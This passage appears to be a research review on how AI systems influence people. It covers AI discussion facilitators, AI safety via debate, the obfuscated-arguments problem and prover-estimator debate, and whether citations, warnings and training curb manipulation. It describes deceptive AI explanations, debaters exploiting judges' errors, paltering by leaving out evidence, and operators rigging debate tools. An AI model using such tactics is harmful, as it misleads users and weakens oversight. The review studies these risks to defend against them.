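Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a chatbot that people used before a group discussion rather than during it. Their experiment had 1,173 American participants in 391 groups of three, each discussing one of three policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Everyone first read a neutral briefing. For the next seven minutes, some talked to the chatbot about their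 view, some wrote about it alone, and some watched an unrelated video. Each group then discussed the policy by text for ten minutes.

The chatbot was instructed not to persuade, praise or criticise, and to keep its replies to two or three sentences. It helped people explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. People who wrote alone were given the same three questions.

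A language model rated the quality of the discussions by scoring each message on seven criteria, including whether it gave reasons, respected counterarguments and looked for common ground. Groups that had used the chatbot scored higher than those that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31), and 61.8% of them scored above the median video group. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot's benefit appeared in groups whose members held opposing views (*d* = 0.38) but not in groups that already leaned the same way (*d* = 0.04).

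The same model, Google's Gemma 4, was both the chatbot and the scorer, so it may have given higher scores to arguments like those it had just encouraged. Human raters scored 108 of the messages, and their total scores correlated with the model's at 0.70 on those that both they and the model marked as relevant. Agreement on one quality, respect for the groups that a policy affects, was close to zero. The chatbot was also instructed to encourage much of what raised a message's score, so the experiment doesn't show that the groups reached wiser conclusions.

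People who talked to the chatbot changed their minds sooner. During those seven minutes, 30.1% changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions in all three conditions had moved in the same direction and by about the same average amount, 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people, but they acknowledge that even a carefully neutral chatbot could.

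The chatbot's instructions let it raise a competing consideration, so it wasn't limited entirely to process. For example, it told one opponent of live facial recognition that supporters might point to the benefits for public safety. Such prompts can shift a group's average even when the chatbot challenges everyone equally. If 80% of people oppose a policy, 20% support it, and each person moves half a point towards the middle, average support rises by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. The conversations are private, so members can't see whether the chatbot challenged others in the same way.

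*Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes preparation with a more explicit goal. Students draft a policy, see how much support a model predicts it would get from 90 people who had been interviewed, and revise it to win more. In a trial with 44 students, those who could also hear the interviewees' reasons reported better perspective-taking. But the tool offered a cash bonus for the most predicted support, so it taught students to pursue endorsement, as the Habermas Machine does.

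An older kind of assistant helps members reword their own messages. Alsobay and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Argyle, Bail and colleagues, who used a language model to help people in divisive conversations phrase their messages so that the other person would feel better understood. Such a tool can change what someone claims even though it adds no arguments. If it softened "this policy is unjust" to "I have concerns about this policy", it would weaken one side's case while making the exchange more pleasant.

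### Testing for steering

Limiting an AI facilitator to matters of process probably reduces its influence. Models that researchers told to persuade often moved political attitudes by around ten points out of 100, while Li and colleagues' chatbot, which was told not to persuade, had no detectable effect on people's final positions. But the charity results suggest that a facilitator that takes no position on the substance can still affect the outcome. Neither Google DeepMind team compared the same facilitator with and without the limit, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

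A better test would name the options of interest in advance, then compare how far members moved towards each one with and without a facilitator. It would also need many more groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of δ points at the usual threshold, when groups' results have a standard deviation of σ, each condition needs about:

16 × (σ / δ)² groups

If σ were 15 points, it would take about 120 groups per condition to detect a 5.5-point shift and 900 to detect a 2-point shift. In the charity experiment, roughly 75 groups discussed each charity under each condition. An experiment of that size could easily find no significant steering even if there were a shift large enough to decide a close vote.

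Steering can also be missed in averages. A facilitator that always repeated the first proposal would raise some groups' results and lower others', leaving the average unchanged. Researchers could detect this by randomly choosing which member's proposal the facilitator repeats and checking whether the group's decision follows it. For tasks with a right answer, they could swap the facts about two options and see whether groups switch their choice.

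Parisi, Li and Alsobay's teams all intended their facilitators to be neutral, so we can learn little from their experiments about what would happen if a city told its facilitator to favour a particular budget. To test this, researchers could give a facilitator a secret preference and let it use only summaries and questions. They could then measure how far groups move towards that preference and how many members notice, and they should test human facilitators the same way.

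## Can debate between persuasive models lead a judge to the truth?

A single AI facilitator can steer a group partly because nobody else in the discussion has the job of catching it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed giving that job to a second model. Two equally capable models argue about a question in front of a judge, who is a person or a weaker model. Each model is rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

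The proposal was mainly a method for training models. Developers would use the judge's verdicts to reward models on questions too hard for people to check directly. Once the models had learned to give answers they could defend, users could read the answers without following the debates.

### The game

Both models see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so if the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both models when both seemed honest, but the models could then gain by agreeing on a lie.

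Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska, and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only needs to know whether the last objection or reply is sound, not everything about both places.

Debate can also reduce a very large question to a small one. Suppose a model claims that 300,000 of the million signatures on a petition are valid. It must then divide that total between the two halves of the list. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half is wrong too, and the other model points to it. The first model then divides that figure in the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single signature, which the judge can check.

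Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. They prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes working out who wins a long board game if both sides play perfectly.

Because real debaters and judges aren't perfect, the proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test. Irving and colleagues first tested this on pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by each revealing three pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The liar could pick misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to one wrong digit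 in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Without that commitment, it won 74.4% of the time.

The three researchers also warned that judges may believe whatever fits their existing views, and that a much stronger debater may tell lies a weaker one can't refute. They conceded that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous".

### When greater skill helps the judge

More persuasive debaters could make a judge more accurate or less accurate, depending on which side starts with the advantage. An invented example shows why. Give the correct case a strength of *c* and the wrong case a strength of *w*, and give both debaters a skill of *k*. Suppose the judge picks the correct answer with this probability:

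1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*c* − *w*)))

| Invented example | Judge's accuracy at skill 1 | Judge's accuracy at skill 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth starts ahead (*c* = 1.5, *w* = 1) | 62% | 82% |
| Neither starts ahead (*c* = 1, *w* = 1) | 50% | 50% |
| Falsehood starts ahead (*c* = 1, *w* = 1.5) | 38% | 18% |

The debaters' skills also have to be roughly equal. If the truth starts ahead but its debater has a skill of 1 and the opponent a skill of 3, the difference becomes 1 × 1.5 − 3 × 1 = −1.5, and the judge is right only 18% of the time.

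The example assumes that skill multiplies the strength of a case. If skill added the same amount to both sides, it would cancel out and the judge's accuracy wouldn't change. Experiments therefore have to show both that the true side starts with an advantage and that skill increases it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It reports a smaller truth advantage for AI persuaders than for human ones, though nobody argued the other side in those conversations.

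### Early experiments with hidden stories

Two experiments in 2022 were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people a human-written argument for each of two answers to a question about a long text. The arguments didn't help them choose the correct answer. A follow-up by the same team, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counterarguments. Judges who could look at the text for a few minutes chose correctly about 72% of the time with the arguments and 75% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

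*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which only the debaters could read. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. An average debate revealed 3.5% of the story. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and most had experience of competitive debating.

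Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. They picked the adviser's answer at random, so it was wrong half the time. They designed this setup to represent a worst case of training on human approval, where people can't tell true answers from false ones and models learn to sound right.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultations. When the adviser in a consultation argued for the wrong answer, it fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultations where the judge made a mistake, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence from a dishonest adviser. An opposing debater can quote the missing passage, so debate may remedy paltering (misleading people with true statements).

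With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a different result, using similar stories and mainly GPT-4 Turbo, now also an old model. To make the model more persuasive, the researchers had it draft up to 16 arguments at a time and used another model to pick the one most likely to win over a judge. The reward model in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' political experiments chose among drafts in much the same way.

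| Who argued and who judged | Judge without help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (2023) | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (2023) | – | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, people judged (2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argued, AI models judged (2024) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then used AI judges to compare debaters of different strengths. As debaters became more persuasive, arguing for the correct answer gave them a larger advantage and the judges became more accurate, as in the first row of the invented example. But when judges heard only one adviser, they became less accurate as advisers became more persuasive, because the advisers improved most at defending wrong answers.

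All this skill came from choosing among drafts, not from training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) instead trained a model by having it debate copies of itself, and reported that this made judges more accurate.

### What the hidden passage contributes

The stories strongly favored the correct answer. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer, so the text clearly supported one side. The debaters could also prove what the text said by quoting it. Removing the quotations made AI judges less accurate. Removing the arguments instead, and leaving only the quotations, made judges more accurate than they were with both, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one.

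Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to need something equivalent to those quotations, such as trusted sources or experimental data. Such evidence is easier to provide for a question about last year's crime figures than for one about why crime fell.

Hiding a passage also makes the judge artificially ignorant. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still works when the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and college-level science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and models of equal or lower ability judged.

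Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and even then the judge did better by reading the article. On the other questions, debate helped a little or not at all. Consultancy is easy to beat because its adviser is wrong half the time, so the comparison with an unaided judge matters more.

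The debaters' limits may explain part of this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that an experiment by Elasky and colleagues the same year found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right.

### Claims on which people already have views

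In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already have opinions to defend, unlike an unfamiliar story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge the truth of claims such as that home-made cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the single adviser, and could cite reference sources. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with the single adviser.

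| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups, including the sceptics, who might have been expected to ignore the side they disliked. But the sceptics also improved with a single adviser, and the difference between their final scores with debate and with a single adviser could be due to chance.

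The single adviser did the most harm when it was wrong and the judge had started out right. Half of the judges in these sessions switched to the wrong answer, including 60% of those with mainstream views. A rough calculation from the published shares shows that mainstream judges who started out right switched to the wrong answer 13% of the time after a debate and 36% after consulting a single adviser.

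Consulting the adviser also left judges overconfident. Their stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.335 after consultations, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. After debates, their score was 0.231, only slightly better than always saying 50%.

Carro and colleagues used a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and no hidden passage. They collected 507 human judgements about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in living things. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed about the same with a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

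This is encouraging, because the case for the truth had no quotations from a hidden text to support it. But the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, while the other groups started at about 50%, so some of its improvement may be a return to the average. After the debate, another group answered a related question instead of the one debated and scored 58.4%, which wasn't reliably better than guessing.

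The best result, 65.3%, came from combining several people's votes after a debate and giving more weight to the more confident people. Letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't improve the result. The voting figures come from regrouping the same participants' answers, so they don't independently confirm that debate works.

### When the wrong side wins

In Michael and colleagues' human debates, about two dozen judgements were wrong. The researchers read all of them and often found more than one cause for an error. In 46% of the errors, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge already had. In a few cases, the honest debater said something false and was caught, which made the true answer look false.

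More skilled debaters would fix the first of these problems, but they might make the third worse. A model that debates the same judge thousands of times can learn which mistakes the judge tends to make. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. The judge became more accurate on mathematical problems, but the debaters learned to exploit its errors. Carro and colleagues also cite another 2026 experiment, in which debate training led to less exploitation of the reward than a standard kind of training with an AI judge, so debate may still improve on current practice.

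In Carro and colleagues' experiments, most AI judges gained much less from debate than human judges did, and some lost accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than random guessing. Developers would like AI judges to replace people because training takes far more verdicts than people can give, but these results suggest that they would have to test each judge first.

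The researchers also had AI judges discuss debates in panels after instructing some of them to hold true beliefs and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, and they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Whether the truth had an advantage evidently depended on which models were on the panel.

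### Arguments too tangled to check

A dishonest debater can also win without persuading anyone of a particular false statement. In the petition example, the model splits its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent chooses which to challenge. A dishonest model can split a claim into pieces that nobody knows how to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a model defends a false conclusion with a chain of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step, and has a 1% chance of guessing it. The judge sees an argument that nobody has refuted. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that such arguments arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

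An earlier solution, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), was to make debaters write out their whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large piece of software, this would mean explaining how and why every part works. The judge and debaters could then no longer concentrate on one small point, which is one of debate's main attractions.

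Prover-estimator debate keeps that attraction without requiring the opponent to locate the bad step. One model, the prover, splits the claim into smaller ones. Its opponent, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If it can't find one that is clearly off, the estimator wins.

In the chain of 100 steps, the estimator might give every step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all right is:

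0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

The conclusion therefore looks doubtful, and a prover that can't find the error either has no clear mistake to point to in the estimates.

An honest prover could lose in the same way. If each step really had a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole chain would have a 90% chance, but nobody can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%. The method therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. A programmer might provide one by using many overlapping tests, so that doubts about any one test hardly matter. The method rejects a correct answer if every argument for it is unstable.

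Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can always win. They also prove that, even if the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without much more computing power. Three of the researchers found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The proofs assume the human judge answers small questions correctly, so they don't deal with a debater who exploits the judge's biases. They also show what ideal players could do, but not whether training would produce such players.

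### What happens without an opponent

Debate relies on persuasion. In the story experiments, developers who wanted more accurate judges had a reason to build more persuasive models. Any separation between a model's persuasiveness and its ability to mislead came from having two of these models argue against each other, and it disappeared when only one argued. Khan and colleagues' advisers used the same models and the same way of choosing drafts as their debaters, and the more persuasive advisers misled judges more.

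Most chatbot users hear from only one model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept its answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultation. A normal chatbot tries to give the right answer, whereas the experimenters' adviser defended a random one, so Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose its answer. The AI judges found it equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent, they were much better at noticing when it had chosen wrongly, and only slightly worse at accepting its answer when it was right.

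An operator could make a debating tool favor one side by removing one debater or, less obviously, by replacing it with a weaker model, so that the tool still appears to present both sides. Debate is safer when a company uses it internally for training, because the company controls both debaters and can keep them equally skilled by using copies of the same model. But the finished model keeps the persuasive skill it learned, and users then interact with it without an opposing debater.

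Training models to debate could also weaken their reluctance to mislead. In the original proposal, both models may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie, but most of the experiments assigned one side the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend it, and adjusted the instructions to make this less common. GPT-5.2's habit of arguing against conspiracy theories it was told to promote would be a fault in a debater assigned the wrong answer, and rewarding models for winning from assigned sides would train that habit away.

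## Do citations, explanations and warnings keep users from being misled?

Someone using an ordinary chatbot has no second model to catch its mistakes. The company that runs it may instead add links to sources, an explanation of each verdict, or a warning that answers can be wrong. These features can make the tool more accurate, make people trust it more, or help people tell when to trust it. For example, citations may make users trust answers more, but that doesn't protect users from being misled if they also trust wrong answers more.

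Suppose a fact-checker labels claims true or false and is right with probability *q*. People accept its verdict with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong, and otherwise choose the opposite. The share of claims they get right is:

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*)

A more accurate tool has a higher *q*, and more trust raises both *a* and *b*. The gap *a* − *b* measures how well trust follows accuracy. It is zero for people who believe everything the tool tells them and for people who believe nothing.

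### Explanations that are wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured all of these quantities in an early experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They had 80 people each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of help: ten Wikipedia passages, a verdict and explanation from GPT-3.5, a pair of GPT-3.5 explanations arguing opposite sides, or the passages together with an explanation that cited them.

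| What people saw | Correct when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | *a* − *b* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Passages and explanation with citations | 87% | 43% | 30 |

The last column follows from the other two. For groups that saw no verdict, it measures how often they happened to reach the same one.

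People given explanations were about as accurate overall as people given passages (74% and 73%) and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. Each group had only 16 people, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, including the eight points that passages and citations seemed to add when the explanation was wrong.

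Sources also helped by making the model more accurate, whether or not users read them. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 78% when it received the passages before answering. If people relied on its explanations as they did in the experiment, this improvement alone would raise their accuracy by about ten points, without making them any better at spotting mistakes.

By the same formula, a short explanation helps users more than the passages do whenever the tool is right more than about 70% of the time. Today's models are probably right well above that rate on claims like these, so explanations should help on average. A good average does little to protect users from a dishonest operator, who can choose which answers are wrong. People who resisted a wrong explanation had often noticed that it contradicted itself, and better models will probably contradict themselves less often.

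Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, tested the effect of deliberate errors. In their experiment, 1,192 Americans rated headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw honest or deceptive feedback written by GPT-3, and could then revise their ratings. The label "true" alone raised belief in a false headline by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. The label "false" alone lowered belief in a true headline by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

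Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones, but they may not have been more convincing, because ratings had further to move in the deceptive direction. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. The results for headlines are safer to use than those for trivia, because one trivia example, "The black box in a plane is black", is labelled true although flight recorders are bright orange.

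People were less convinced by a deceptive explanation for a false headline when its reasons didn't support the verdict, so they evidently paid some attention to whether the argument made sense. That might protect them from a clumsy attempt to mislead with true facts, but not from one in which the facts are chosen to fit the conclusion.

Even a tool that rarely endorses falsehoods can leave people no better informed. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, gave 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5 rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false, and was unsure about the rest.

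The study's score was the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered this score by 4.5 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 0.9, so the experiment doesn't show that they did harm overall. Fact-checks written by people raised the score by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines.

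The harm was clearer for particular headlines. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when it was unsure. People may have taken "unsure" as a mild endorsement, though the 9.1-point rise is based on only two headlines.

### Whether citations are right, and whether anyone opens them

ChatGPT 3.5 had no sources to link to, but current assistants usually do. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest checks of how assistants use those sources. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

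According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% of the AI assistants' answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major errors of fact. The sourcing figure combines missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, so the share of citations that failed to support their claims could be much lower. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since assistants compete with them for readers.

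ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants. Much of the problem therefore seems to have come from how Google built Gemini. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with any significant problem had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier BBC study that year.

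In a newer test, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia (Huo 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer with a quick search could therefore end up with a less reliable answer.

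Users can catch a wrong answer from a good citation only if they open it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which pages people visited while answering six difficult questions with help from a GPT-4.1 chatbot. The 199 participants could use any other source and earned a small bonus for each right answer. The chatbot gave each of them three right answers and three wrong ones, all with working links.

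Only 1% of the pages people opened, excluding AI tools, were links from the chatbot. A "Web Search" button just below the chatbot gave people an easy alternative, and the figure doesn't show what share of the links they clicked. But people clearly didn't rely on the links to check answers. The links could still have made the wrong answers look well supported, though the experiment had no version without links for comparison.

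People accepted wrong answers even though they were free to check them. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, depending mainly on how they already felt about chatbots. DeVerna and colleagues saw a similar split when they made ChatGPT's fact-checks optional. About half the participants opened nearly all of them, and the others opened about seven or eight out of 40. Optional checks may therefore mostly help people who are already careful.

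Checking doesn't always help, either. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI tool were more likely to answer correctly, but people who visited a larger number of ordinary websites were not. The researchers had written most of the questions so that a search would turn up conflicting or partly correct sources. They also cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

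### Friendly chatbots and buttons for checking

A warm tone can make people trust a chatbot's answers more, even when the facts in them stay the same. Half of the participants in that experiment used a warm version of the chatbot, which reworded the same answers, added emojis and began with "Amazing question!" They agreed with its wrong answers more often than participants who used the neutral version.

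Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested conversational style together with several ways of prompting people to check. They told 477 people they were helping to test a health assistant, which then gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People put more trust in the more conversational version, which Digital Trends describes as making small talk, remembering details and typing its replies out gradually.

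Each person also saw the assistant's answer with either no checking aid, a small icon warning that it might be wrong, a button they could press to see whether evidence supported it, or a version of that button they had to press before continuing. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice pressed it (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Those people may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the required button is a fairer test of what checking does.

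The assistant was always wrong, so the experiment measured whether people accepted wrong answers but not right ones. A button that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. A better test would have the assistant give correct advice half the time.

In 2022, Sundar's group at Penn State recommended that developers make the explanations of AI health systems more conversational, because people trusted them more. Both studies found that conversation increased trust, and they differ mainly in whether the system deserved it. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, trust rose more when the chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory.

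### Warning people about persuasion

The small icon had no effect in the health experiment, but a more detailed warning can work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people before a conversation that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The paper reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans, and had not been peer reviewed when it was released in September. The chatbot generally argued against each person's starting opinion.

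In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the change in their views by 1.8 points out of 100. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, with an interval that just included zero. A warning that also told some participants which side the chatbot was instructed to argue for reduced the change by 3.5 points, so knowing the side made no detectable difference.

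Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. In points, the combined reduction was 2.1, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4, which would suggest a reduction of only about a quarter. The figures don't contradict each other, because the averages weight topics differently, but the 48% estimate is less certain than its interval implies.

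The 8.4 points are also a poor measure of persuasion, because part of the shift would have happened without the chatbot's arguments. Someone who picks an unusually extreme rating by accident will tend to give a more moderate one next time, and the chatbot usually argued in that direction. This doesn't affect the comparison between people who saw a warning and people who didn't, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

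The experiments didn't test whether warnings also weaken accurate advice. If so, warnings could reduce the advantage of honest tools as well as the power of dishonest ones. For example, a warning that halved the effects of both correction and promotion would also halve GPT-4o's 6.4-point truth advantage under a truth constraint.

Two results suggest that the damage might be smaller than that, but neither settles the question. General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points after the warnings, which could be chance, but people can keep their general opinion of AI while discounting what a particular chatbot tells them. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken its corrections, but the experiment could have missed even a halving of their effect.

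To test whether warnings keep users from being misled, an experiment could give each participant either accurate or misleading advice, with or without a warning, and then measure whether they believe the facts. It could also leave a few weeks between the warning and the conversation, because both experiments discussed here showed the warning just beforehand, when people were most likely to remember it.

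A propagandist won't add a warning to their own chatbot, but schools, browser makers and phone makers could show a general one without knowing what any particular chatbot has been told to do.

### What a citation can't show

Citations let readers check a chatbot's claims. But a chatbot can also mislead people by leaving facts out, which is called paltering, and its citations cover only the claims it includes.

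Suppose there are ten equally good studies of whether free buses reduce traffic. Three found that they do, and seven found no change. Starting from even odds, let each positive study double the odds that free buses work and each negative one halve them. Someone who reads all ten studies gets:

odds = 2³ / 2⁷ = 1/16, or a probability of about 6%

A chatbot promoting free buses could cite only the three positive studies. A reader who takes them as the whole of the evidence gets:

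odds = 2³ = 8, or a probability of about 89%

A chatbot's answer can mislead by leaving out context even when every claim is accurate and every link supports it. A careful reader who opens the links will find that the chatbot reported the sources correctly, and may trust its conclusion more as a result. An automatic check of citations can't judge missing context, but the EBU and BBC assessed it separately from sourcing in their audit.

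One remedy is to show the strongest evidence against each answer. In the closest test of this, Si and colleagues showed people explanations for both sides. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when GPT-3.5's usual explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the usual explanation was right. If those figures held for other models, showing both sides would improve average accuracy only for tools that were right less than 60% of the time.

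Some of that loss arose because GPT-3.5 had to argue for both sides, even when one had no good case, and sometimes invented facts. To support the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins, it wrote that Wikipedia confirmed this, although he ranked fifth. Verified quotations, like those in the debate experiments, would have made inventing facts harder. The people who saw both sides also got no overall verdict. A tool could give its verdict first and then quote the best evidence against it. This might keep more of the benefit when the tool is right, but none of these experiments tried it.

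A tool could also list the sources it found but didn't cite, since many assistants cite only some of what they find. A simple program could do this without a model writing anything. In the bus example, the titles of the seven other studies might be enough to make a reader suspicious. But readers would need time to look at the list, and it would include only what the search had found. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims.

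An operator who controls the search can remove the seven studies before the chatbot sees them, and the list of unused sources would then be empty. A separate tool that runs its own search could still find them. People who consulted a second AI tool did better, but this is only weak evidence that a second tool might help, since they chose to consult it and may have differed in other ways. A second tool would also help less if it relied on the same search engine as the first.

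## Can training keep a model's competence and remove its manipulation?

Citations and warnings leave the model unchanged. A developer could instead try to train a model that explains things well but doesn't manipulate people.

Removing manipulation could mean reducing a model's propensity to manipulate people, its capability to do so, or an operator's ability to make it do so. Propensity is how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use, and capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to bring it out. The operator's control lies between the two and covers what new instructions or retraining can make the model do.

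Training may preserve a model's competence and reduce manipulation in its ordinary behaviour, yet still leave a determined operator able to bring the manipulation back. Suppose a city's chatbot uses scare tactics in 9% of its replies about free buses, and training cuts this to 1%. Its propensity to manipulate has fallen, but the mayor's office may be able to raise the rate to 30% by rewriting the instructions. If the chatbot refuses those instructions but an afternoon of retraining removes the refusal, then it was still capable of manipulation. GPT-5.2, for example, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories and still corrected them well, but the researchers who tested it didn't try retraining it.

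### Why approval training rewards agreement

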